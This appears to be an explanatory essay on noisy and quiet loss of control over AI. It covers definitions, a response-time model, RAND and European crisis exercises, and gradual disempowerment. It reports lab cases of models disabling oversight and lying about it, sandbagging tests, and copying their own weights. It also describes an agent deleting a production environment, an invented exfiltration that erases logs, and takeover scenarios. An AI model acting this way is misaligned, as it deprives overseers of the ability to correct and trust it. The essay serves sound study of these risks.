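# Noisy and quiet loss of control over AI, and what each demands of those who must respond

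## What noisy and quiet loss of control are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "loss of control" for cases where general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, runs without anyone in control of it, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The worry is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. Experts disagree about how likely this outcome is. Some take the possibility of human extinction seriously. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will expose dangerous behaviour and let people stop it.

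That last hope depends on people as much as on machines. Somebody has to notice the problem, believe it is real, decide what to do and act before it is too late. The form the failure takes partly determines how well they manage. People could lose control in a way that everyone notices, for instance if AI systems attacked power grids. They could also lose it without any alarm, by handing over decisions one at a time until they could no longer take them back.

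The 2026 definition sets a high bar, and broader ones are in use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to AI. It quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with no condition about cost or permanence. The definition in a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a still broader account. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some control to quite modest AI without any AI gaining it. On this view, loss of control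 comes in degrees, and the potential for it has existed for a long time.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, surveyed such definitions, found no consensus, and proposed the term "bounded" loss of control for events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. The term is also useful in a slightly wider sense, for any lesser case from which people can recover. These cases are worth considering alongside the strict definition because that definition depends on whether people can regain control, and officials have to act in the first days of an incident, before anyone knows.

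### What the responders notice

A noisy failure has effects that soon become obvious to the people who could respond. A quiet failure grows while those people do not notice it or do not treat it as a failure. Both terms describe the situation of the responders, who may be an AI system's operators, a company's security staff, a regulator or a cabinet. The terms are descriptive, not an established taxonomy, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no standardised terminology for these scenarios.

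The definition does not depend on severity. A trivial outage can be noisy, and a failure that ends in human extinction could be quiet until very late. The definition does not depend on speed either, although writers on the subject often conflate speed with noisiness. Barrett and colleagues, summarising the literature, describe one kind of loss of control as an "overt and quick takeover" and contrast it with a gradual accumulation of threats. "Overt" and "quick" are separate properties, and cases with only one of them are easy to find.

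*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of control, describes two such cases. In the first, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug-fixing task, chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. The failure was fast and obvious. The second case is a general pattern. As agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority without intending to. The table compares these two cases with two invented ones.

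| | Noticed | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A coding agent deletes a production environment and causes a 13-hour outage (December 2025) | Within ten minutes an agent copies its model files to an outside server and erases the log entry (invented) |
| **Slow** | Over three years a hospital's auditors find doctors overruling the diagnostic AI less and less, and report it as a safety problem (invented) | Operators check a useful agent's work less and less, and hand it decisions they never meant to give |

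The invented case in the top right is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model had the opportunity to copy code and weights, which the researchers had presented to it as its own, to new servers, and did so. The bottom row is more instructive. Its two cells could describe the same hospital, with doctors who behave the same way. The only difference is that in one cell somebody keeps count and somebody with authority treats the count as bad news.

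A failure can therefore be noisy to one group and quiet to another. Engineers at a company may watch an agent misbehave for a week while the regulator who could order a shutdown hears nothing about it. The failure is still quiet to that regulator, and for every purpose that needs the regulator's powers.

### Concealed and diffuse failures

Quiet failures stay quiet for two different reasons. In a concealed failure, an attacker or an AI system hides what is going on. A diffuse failure happens in the open, through small steps that no one adds up or counts as harm.

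There is fairly plentiful laboratory evidence of the behaviours that concealment would involve. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions on their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which collects these results, also notes that penalising such behaviour in training, the obvious remedy, can produce models whose outputs evade the monitoring. An instruction to succeed at all costs pushes models strongly towards such behaviour, and none of this evidence establishes how often they would do the same unprompted. It does mean that people monitoring a model cannot take a clean record at face value.

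Diffuse failure needs no such capability. Bollinger and colleagues make this point about AI agents that an institution has legitimately deployed and that then optimise beyond their intended parameters. They rank this scenario as the nearer-term priority for detection because current systems are already capable of it. The scenario can also mix the two kinds. An agent may offer plausible justifications that obscure the true scope of its operations, while the operators who should see through them have grown used to approving its work.

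The distinction matters because the two kinds call for different remedies. Better sensors and more searching help against concealment, and once an investigator finds the hidden thing, most people agree that it is a problem. A diffuse failure can survive discovery. An analyst can publish the figures and the failure may stay quiet anyway, since readers look at the same numbers and see efficiency. Here the missing piece is an agreed total and an escalation threshold, meaning a condition fixed in advance that turns a routine problem into an emergency. (Some failures go unseen for a duller reason: the log exists and nobody reads it. Neglect of that sort prolongs either kind.)

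Crisis researchers have a similar concept, the creeping crisis, which Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard describe in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020) as a threat whose potential to disrupt society people do not fully understand. Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) lists the project's examples, including the climate, pandemics, drug-resistant bacteria and cyber threats, all slow-acting dangers that can turn acute if nobody addresses them in time. The fit is imperfect because "creeping" refers to speed, which leaves out the ten-minute theft in the table, and because the concept covers both threats that arrive by stealth and threats that everybody can see.

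### Whimpers, bangs and perfect storms

An early version of the contrast appears in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought an AI catastrophe would probably not match the usual picture, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise, and he described two other ways it could happen.

The slow one arises because machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure over short periods. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but it gets no quick signal of success when helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. As the technology improves, it advances measurable goals faster than those that are hard to measure. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security, eventually by hiding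 failures. Companies deliver profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice the problems and fix the measures, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and people leave those to trial and error too.

This ending is hard to respond to because a consensus that things have gone wrong may never form. People do get richer for a time. Informed observers argue in good faith about whether the new arrangement is any worse than corporate lobbying or corrupt officials. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it is an almost purely diffuse failure. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later made a related argument about "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

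The abrupt ending, "going out with a bang", would take longer to develop than its name suggests. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain it. Such systems would at first be useful and look harmless, and testing for good behaviour would reward whichever of them best imitated it. At some point society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on the systems would have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would start a cascade of failures. The destruction would be obvious, and there would be no opportunity to correct course.

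Everyone would notice that ending, but the failure as a whole would not count as noisy, because it stays concealed for years and its effects become plain only after the chance to reverse it has gone. Christiano also described a version with no overt catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it is ignored. What one calls the event therefore depends on whether one dates it from the blackout, in which case responders face a loud emergency, or from the first system that hid its aims, in which case they are very late.

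Another argument in the post bears directly on institutions. Christiano doubted that people could muster a response that required sacrifice without a clear warning shot, and observed that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may get no medium-sized warnings at all. Handling bounded failures well would then leave everyone less prepared for the large one. This is a conjecture and can be doubted, because an organisation that catches small failures also builds up records, staff and habits that it would not otherwise have. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the post, which is a story about the future, offers no data.

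In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the noisy kind decisive risk and the quiet kind accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility that a single superintelligent system, reaching everything at once, causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to human extinction or unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions caused by many ordinary systems. Disruptions in separate areas worsen one another and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

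Kasirzadeh illustrates the second path with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, synthetic media has ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and hackers can use many poorly secured household devices to launch attacks. Each problem looks manageable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts bring down markets that manipulation had already destabilised, and governments cannot restore order because the public no longer trusts them. Regional wars follow. The cyberattack is the fast, visible part of the collapse, but a healthier society might have survived it.

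So a slow process can end in a sudden collapse, and a responder who prepares only for the collapse arrives after most of the damage is done. Christiano's whimper differs from Kasirzadeh's path because it needs no trigger and may never produce a crisis that anyone could date. Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks call for centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends many monitoring bodies in different sectors that share data, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk.

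Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, and replies that acknowledging the complexity allows more targeted monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signals. This only partly answers the objection, because Kasirzadeh leaves the values of those thresholds to later work. Without them, monitors would not know when to raise the alarm, which is also why diffuse failures stay quiet.

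The third pair of terms concerns what the AI system does. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes active loss of control as AI systems behaving in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring information about their actions or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing systems because they trust the results. Competition encourages this delegation, since a company or government that delegates more may stay ahead of rivals that delegate less.

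Both active and passive loss of control can be noisy or quiet. An AI system that undermines control benefits from secrecy, so much active loss of control would be concealed. Passive loss will usually be diffuse, but it can become noisy within hours if unsupervised automated systems interact badly and halt a market. Researchers have paid less attention to passive loss. The 2025 edition reported that passive scenarios had received particularly limited study, and the 2026 edition covers only active scenarios in its section on loss of control, leaving passive ones to a footnote.

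### The response chain and the time it has

Response capacity is the ability to complete a sequence of tasks in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) orders these tasks as detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat and recovery. This sequence closely follows the incident-response lifecycle of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neutralisation can count as the last part of containment. Decision should be a separate step, because governments and large companies take a long time to act on what they know.

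The chain has five links. Detection means that someone notices a sign of trouble. Verification means confirming that the sign is real and finding out what lies behind it, including who or what caused the event (attribution). Decision means that a person or body with authority chooses a response. Containment means that the response stops the failure from spreading. Recovery means repairing the damage and restoring normal operation.

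All but the last have to fit inside the response window, the time between the start of a failure and the point after which nobody can reverse it. Let D be the time from the start of the failure to its detection, V the time that verification takes, J the time for the decision (the judgement) and C the time for containment. With W for the response window, the condition for success is

D + V + J + C < W

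Recovery is not in the sum because repairs can continue after the danger has passed. The formula simplifies by assuming that the steps happen one after another. A company can, for example, disconnect a server on suspicion alone and verify afterwards, which saves time but causes more false alarms. Responders also don't know W while the failure is under way. Gruetzemacher notes that some failures may run faster than human decision cycles. V and J alone would then exceed the window, and only containment that starts automatically could succeed.

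Two examples show how the sum works. All the numbers in them are invented.

Suppose first that AI agents running on rented servers seize the software that balances electricity supply across several countries. The response window is 96 hours, after which the agents will have spread to too many machines for anyone to remove them. The lights go out at once, so detection takes only 1 hour. Verification takes 40, because engineers must rule out a software fault and a human attacker. The governments concerned then spend 36 hours deciding whether to shut down data centres that hospitals and banks also use, and carrying out the shutdown takes another 30. The response takes 107 hours in total and finishes 11 hours too late, even though the crisis has been visible worldwide from the start. Faster detection could have saved at most 1 hour, but halving the decision time would have cut the total to 89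 hours, 7 hours inside the window.

In the second example, a country's welfare agency lets an AI system settle simple claims, then harder ones, then appeals. The response window is eight years, or 96 months. By its end, the last officials able to decide a case unaided have left, and the agency can no longer work without the system. The agency openly discloses each extension in an annual report, but 66 months pass before anyone puts the reports together and asks who is running the agency. A commission then takes 14 months to establish that officials no longer exercise real judgement, parliament takes 12 to legislate, and retraining staff and returning cases to them takes 18. The response therefore finishes at month 110, 14 months after the window closes. If the agency had counted each year the decisions that no human had examined, and someone had been required to respond when the count passed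 a threshold, detection might have come at month 30. The same steps would then have finished at month 74.

If the system had been hiding its growing role, detection might have taken even longer. But once an auditor found the evidence, verification and decision would probably have been quick, because few legislators would need a year to conclude that secret control of a public agency is bad.

If anything, the second example understates the responders' difficulty, because it treats containment time as fixed, and in a diffuse failure that time tends to grow. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), automation leaves people least prepared for the cases where oversight matters most: rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity and skill. An agency that tried to take back its appeals at month 30 could call on officials who had decided appeals two years earlier, but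 at month 80 it would have to train beginners, with few people left to teach them.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described where this leads. He imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees", which together form a system much more powerful than the humans who built it. The humans would have no other way to get the work done. If they tried to reverse course, the system could stop them, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose the attempt.

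## Simulated AI emergencies: what officials did when the crisis was obvious

Governments have little experience of AI emergencies, so evidence about how officials would handle one comes largely from tabletop exercises, structured discussions in which participants play officials facing a simulated crisis. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks cites a precedent in nuclear strategy, where researchers use games to examine how people judge under uncertainty because they have no nuclear war between states to study. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of disruption by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). RAND had earlier used the same format for nuclear proliferation, and then for the information-warfare crisis described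 in its *Strategic Information Warfare*.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

One scenario in the series comes very close to a noisy loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and players were to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses in computer systems would have changed little by then.

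Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials, some very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 players in the fourth run had a government background, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

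The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They communicate with no one, and their motives are unknown. This scenario would meet the strict definition of loss of control, and it is noisy from the start.

### Three suspects, three responses

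Everybody could see the attack, but what the participants wanted to do about it depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| AI agents out of control | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

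A president cannot do all of this at once, because mobilising against China in the Taiwan Strait would ruin the chances of the close cooperation with Beijing that a worldwide hunt for rogue agents requires. If Washington blamed China for something AI agents had done, it would turn on the partner it most needed while the agents kept spreading. If it instead blamed AI agents for a Chinese attack, it might share its defensive plans with the attacker.

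Waiting also has risks. Participants in every run worried about further attacks and said that uncertainty about what was coming would push them towards more aggressive action. Officials would therefore be under the most pressure to retaliate when they knew least about who was responsible.

In this scenario, detection takes almost no time and verification takes a week. Even a week may be too long. Many participants thought that if a rogue AI agent was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible, because the agents had spread so far by the second turn. A week is also optimistic, since the US and British governments took months to publicly blame anyone for the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks of 2017. A real cabinet might never get the confirmation that the players received automatically in the second turn. The designers also skipped the week itself, when a real government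 would have had to act on its suspicions.

Besides whether AI agents had carried out the attack, participants wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. The answers could overlap, because a state might launch an agent and then lose control of it. Ordinary crimes can already involve a similar mix of suspects. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked an American company's coding agent to help find places to sell it.

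The script partly explains the finding about attribution. The designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and listed uncertainty about it among the matters to decide, so every group could be expected to discuss it. They also supplied courses of action for the players to debate. But the responses would conflict even without the script, because a government cannot easily treat the same country as an enemy and an indispensable partner in the same week.

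### Acting before anyone knows who did it

Participants also looked for steps that would be right whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems. They also suggested isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and drawing up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

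Measures like these allow containment to begin before verification ends. In the invented electricity crisis described earlier, the response took 107 hours when only 96 were available, partly because each step waited for the one before it. If the governments had agreed in advance that engineers could complete half of the 30-hour shutdown while others were still looking for the cause, the response would have taken 92 hours and finished in time, although nobody would have identified the culprit sooner.

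"No-regret" is a slight exaggeration. Isolating a data centre can help against any attacker, but it also cuts off the hospitals and banks that rely on it, and if the suspicion is wrong, that disruption will have been for nothing. Participants expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates that they did not have. Strengthening a whole country's defences also takes far longer than a week. Most of the list is better suited to the years before a crisis.

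### What the players found missing

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but participants doubted that the US government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to take offline first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is little help in choosing individual facilities, such as which water plant to disconnect.

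Private companies build and operate most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad, so the government would need working arrangements with many firms, some of them foreign. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, presumably because a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over the network. Two groups discussed the risks these switches might pose to security and civil rights.

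The government also could not understand the AI without outside help. Participants wanted to capture copies of the model and study them quickly, but noted that most of the expertise is in private companies. Officials would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the agents were doing. Some participants therefore proposed a rapid partnership with AI developers instead of a purely governmental team.

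All four groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any emergency so that both sides would already know the subject and each other. They also wanted backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care, and some way to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the officials coordinating the response might have no secure way to communicate.

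Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players thought the scale of the threat might justify a kind of civil defence, in which people destroyed potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Participants agreed that the government should have a detailed plan before such an attack, and that it had none. A separate RAND report on emergency preparedness addressed this gap in the same year.

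These are wish lists, since players could ask for a capability without giving anything up. Notetakers recorded what participants requested and what their discussions seemed to imply, and RAND analysts then picked out the most important issues. The exercise gives a fair idea of what officials would lack. But Smith and colleagues do not report what each group finally recommended to the president, so the exercise reveals hardly anything about whether officials would strike China, wait or order a shutdown. The demand for selective shutdown is among the firmer results because it came up in all four runs, although the designers made small changes between them. The researchers suggest that future players might be given the ability to attribute the attack quickly, which would test whether knowing the culprit helps as much as these participants believed.

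### When attacks add up to a crisis

The 26 deaths and wave of hijacked machines in the American exercise were plainly an emergency, but European officials facing a less dramatic scenario had to ask whether theirs was one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

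In the scenario, the players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Strictly speaking, this is misuse and not loss of control, because people direct the attacks, but officials still have to work through the same response chain.

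The participants got stuck at a different point from the Americans. They disagreed about when the pace and scale of the attacks turned a routine operational problem into a national crisis, since one more cyberattack on a company is ordinary news, and they spent time debating this that they could have spent responding. The scenario was meant to be an acute crisis, but it had the main feature of a diffuse failure, which is that people can see the individual events but don't agree on what they add up to. The participants' remedy was to agree on an escalation threshold in advance. As a hypothetical example, a government might decide that AI-enabled attacks on ten hospitals in a month would automatically trigger a cabinet meeting.

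Verification was also difficult because the officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves. They depended on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had an obvious interest in playing the risks down. The government had a similar interest, because acting against the company, a strategic asset, meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting political and economic damage. Part of this conflict came from the script, since the designers chose to make the developer a national champion. But players in both sets of exercises depended on private knowledge, including the American players, who had no financial tie to the attacker.

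Participants wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI risks, and they saw public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges the European Union to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models, and a European government would have less leverage over a foreign company it had never funded. In the second turn the leverage disappeared, because a government can tell a company to restrict access to its model but cannot recall copies that criminals have already downloaded.

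Other gaps had also appeared in the American exercise. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. Players debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries, and found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. They were more definite about public communication. Specific, practical information for the people most at risk seemed more useful to them than general warnings or silence.

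The European groups consisted entirely of senior officials, so they are better evidence than the mixed American groups of what governments lack, but hardly better evidence of what a cabinet would do. An official who plays a minister for an afternoon does not have to answer to voters or face the consequences of a mistaken shutdown.

### Has anyone rehearsed a slow loss?

RAND's series covers much more than cyberattacks. In a post announcing the first published report from the series, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, on subjects including economic disruption, rogue agents and geopolitical flashpoints. One of the scenarios could in principle involve a slow loss of human influence, but the published descriptions suggest otherwise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each exercise in the series as presenting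 "an acute crisis" for national or economic security.

One scenario begins with the news that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Much of the discussion was about whether such technical claims were true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants put better biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list of needs. These would speed up detection, but the disease would have become obvious sooner or later without them.

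The format makes a slow loss of control hard to simulate. Two turns a week apart cover too little time to show a change that takes eight years. Players in Robot Insurgency also had to assume that the world around the crisis stayed much the same, but a gradual loss of influence would change that world. And anyone playing a member of the Principals Committee knows that something has gone badly wrong because the committee is meeting, whereas a diffuse failure may never lead it to meet.

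*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) is probably the closest RAND comes to studying slower harm. It draws partly on five tabletop exercises and focuses on what businesses and civil society could do about AI's risks. Its recommendations include keeping an inventory of AI uses, procedures that let people override consequential automated decisions, and planning for workforce transitions, all of which would be useful against a gradual loss of influence. However, it does not test whether a government would notice that it was losing authority.

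AI companies also rehearse for noisy emergencies. According to Curi, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately been planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, though an OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planners mainly fear a public and political revolt, which a slow loss of control might never provoke, and they spend most of their effort educating members of Congress before one happens.

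One exception comes from outside the security world. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes a workshop planned for July 2026 in Washington, with participants from unions, industry and civil society. In its "Slow" scenario for 2030, AI improves ever more slowly and remains concentrated in knowledge work. Underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread, but headline unemployment does not reach the levels that would normally prompt a response. Participants start from that future and work backwards to what people should have begun doing in 2026, so the discussion can start without anyone declaring an emergency.

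Here too, it is hard to tell what AI caused. US employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, but Partnership on AI notes a dispute over whether AI was the cause or an excuse for companies that had overhired during the pandemic. The workshop's subject is also narrower than loss of control, because people could keep their jobs and incomes and still lose their say in how their society is run.

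## Gradual disempowerment: the argument that control could be lost without an emergency

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could live comfortably and still lose their say. It argues that ordinary progress in AI could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even with no sudden leap in ability and no system plotting a takeover. Christiano's "whimper" is similar, but Kulveit and colleagues also propose an explanation of why institutions serve people and what could make them stop.

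### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures give people much, but far from all, of what they want. People secure some of this deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more. A treasury needs taxpayers with jobs, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a story survives only if people retell it, so institutions that ruin the people they rely on tend to fail. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

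AI could end the need for human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that the machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. If an AI system can choose the sum as well, that person has less work left to move to.

Competition already pushes companies and governments to delegate, and it would then reward whoever replaced people fastest. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay social contributions and a minimum wage and follow safety rules. Expectations also speed up the replacement, because students and employers stop investing in a skill once they think machines will soon have it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

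In the economy, most people earn their money by working, and their spending influences what companies produce. People who lost their wages would also lose much of their influence as customers. In culture, harmful ideologies have been limited because a community they ruined could not keep spreading them. AI systems that write, recommend and even consume content could keep such ideas going even if they benefited nobody. Kulveit and colleagues give the fairly harmless early example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

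The argument about the state rests on a historical comparison with "rentier states", the political science term for governments funded by oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep elites and the army loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might end up in a similar position. It could also automate its police and weapons, which would remove the officers who sometimes refuse orders.

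Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not keep each other in check, because influence between them can work against people as easily as for them. Voters can restrain companies, for instance, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both laws and public attitudes. If AI companies came to dominate the economy, they could likewise use their wealth to win laws and public support for further automation.

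Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Neither would count as loss of control in the strict sense if people could still reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and says that disempowerment is permanent only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues' six claims support the loss of influence better than they support its permanence.

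### A treasury that stops needing workers

An invented country shows how the process might look from inside. It taxes wages at 30% and company profits at 20%. Profits are the output left after wages are paid. They go to a small number of owners, so ordinary households live on wages and, later, on state payments. The amounts are in billions, adjusted for inflation, and the population stays the same.

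| Year | Output | Wages | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Wages' share of tax revenue | State payments | Household income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0 | 420 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 650 | 195 | 130 | 60% | 0 | 455 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 600 | 180 | 280 | 39% | 80 | 500 |
| 15 | 3,500 | 350 | 105 | 630 | 14% | 350 | 595 |

In year 5, a citizen has had a pay rise and likes the software that now does the dull half of the job. A statistician reports record output and record wages, and notes further down that wages have fallen from 60% of output to 50%. The finance minister sees revenue up by a quarter without any tax increase, and is happy to grant the AI companies the faster building permits they have asked for.

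By year 10 total wages are back where they started. The citizen works fewer hours, but a new state payment more than makes up for the lost pay. The statistician announces the highest household incomes ever recorded. Companies now supply most of the minister's revenue, so their representatives get more of the minister's time than the unions do. The ministry has begun using an AI system to draft its budget, because its officials can no longer follow the companies' accounts.

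In year 15, the citizen is 42% better off than at the start and gets 59% of household income from the state. There are still elections, and every party promises to protect the payments. The statistician publishes more records, based on data that the companies' systems supply and nobody in the office can check. The minister would like to tax profits more heavily, but the AI system advises that the companies would leave, and that advice may well be correct.

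At the start, workers could have cut the treasury's revenue by 69% by staying at home, even if profits had held up. Fifteen years later they could cut it by only 14%, while the government could withhold more than half of their income. Nobody has lost the vote, and the measure that did most to reverse the balance was popular. Redistribution repairs household incomes by making people depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer relies on their taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues call "shifting the burden".

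The example does not show that the government would abuse its position. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its workers. Oil wealth may weaken a government's reasons to listen to its citizens without removing the habits and laws that make it listen.

### Why the alarm might not sound

A process like this one weakens every link of the response chain. Detection is harder because the figures people watch most closely improve. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. Wage data would therefore look most encouraging in the years when changing course was easiest.

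It is not obvious what someone trying to verify a gradual loss of control should look for. An investigator of a cyberattack looks for an intruder and a time of entry, but the invented country has neither. Its contracts were legal, its ministers acted reasonably, and year 9 differed little from year 8. An inquiry could establish that wages' share of revenue had fallen from 69% to 14% and still find no decision that anyone should have made differently.

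Acting would mean taking something away from people who are satisfied with it, including the companies, the recipients of state payments and the ministers who get credit for growth. Some thoughtful people would also deny that anything had gone wrong. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a detailed critique of the argument, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A cabinet with one minister who held this view could not all agree that delegation was harmful, as they would about a blackout.

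Containment gets harder because the institutions that would carry it out are losing skilled people, as the welfare agency described earlier did. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people would eventually also lack the social standing to contest what AI systems decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI autonomy, mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. Countries would also struggle to act alone, because one that held back might be outgrown by countries whose citizens had less power. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

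### Would owners and voters keep control?

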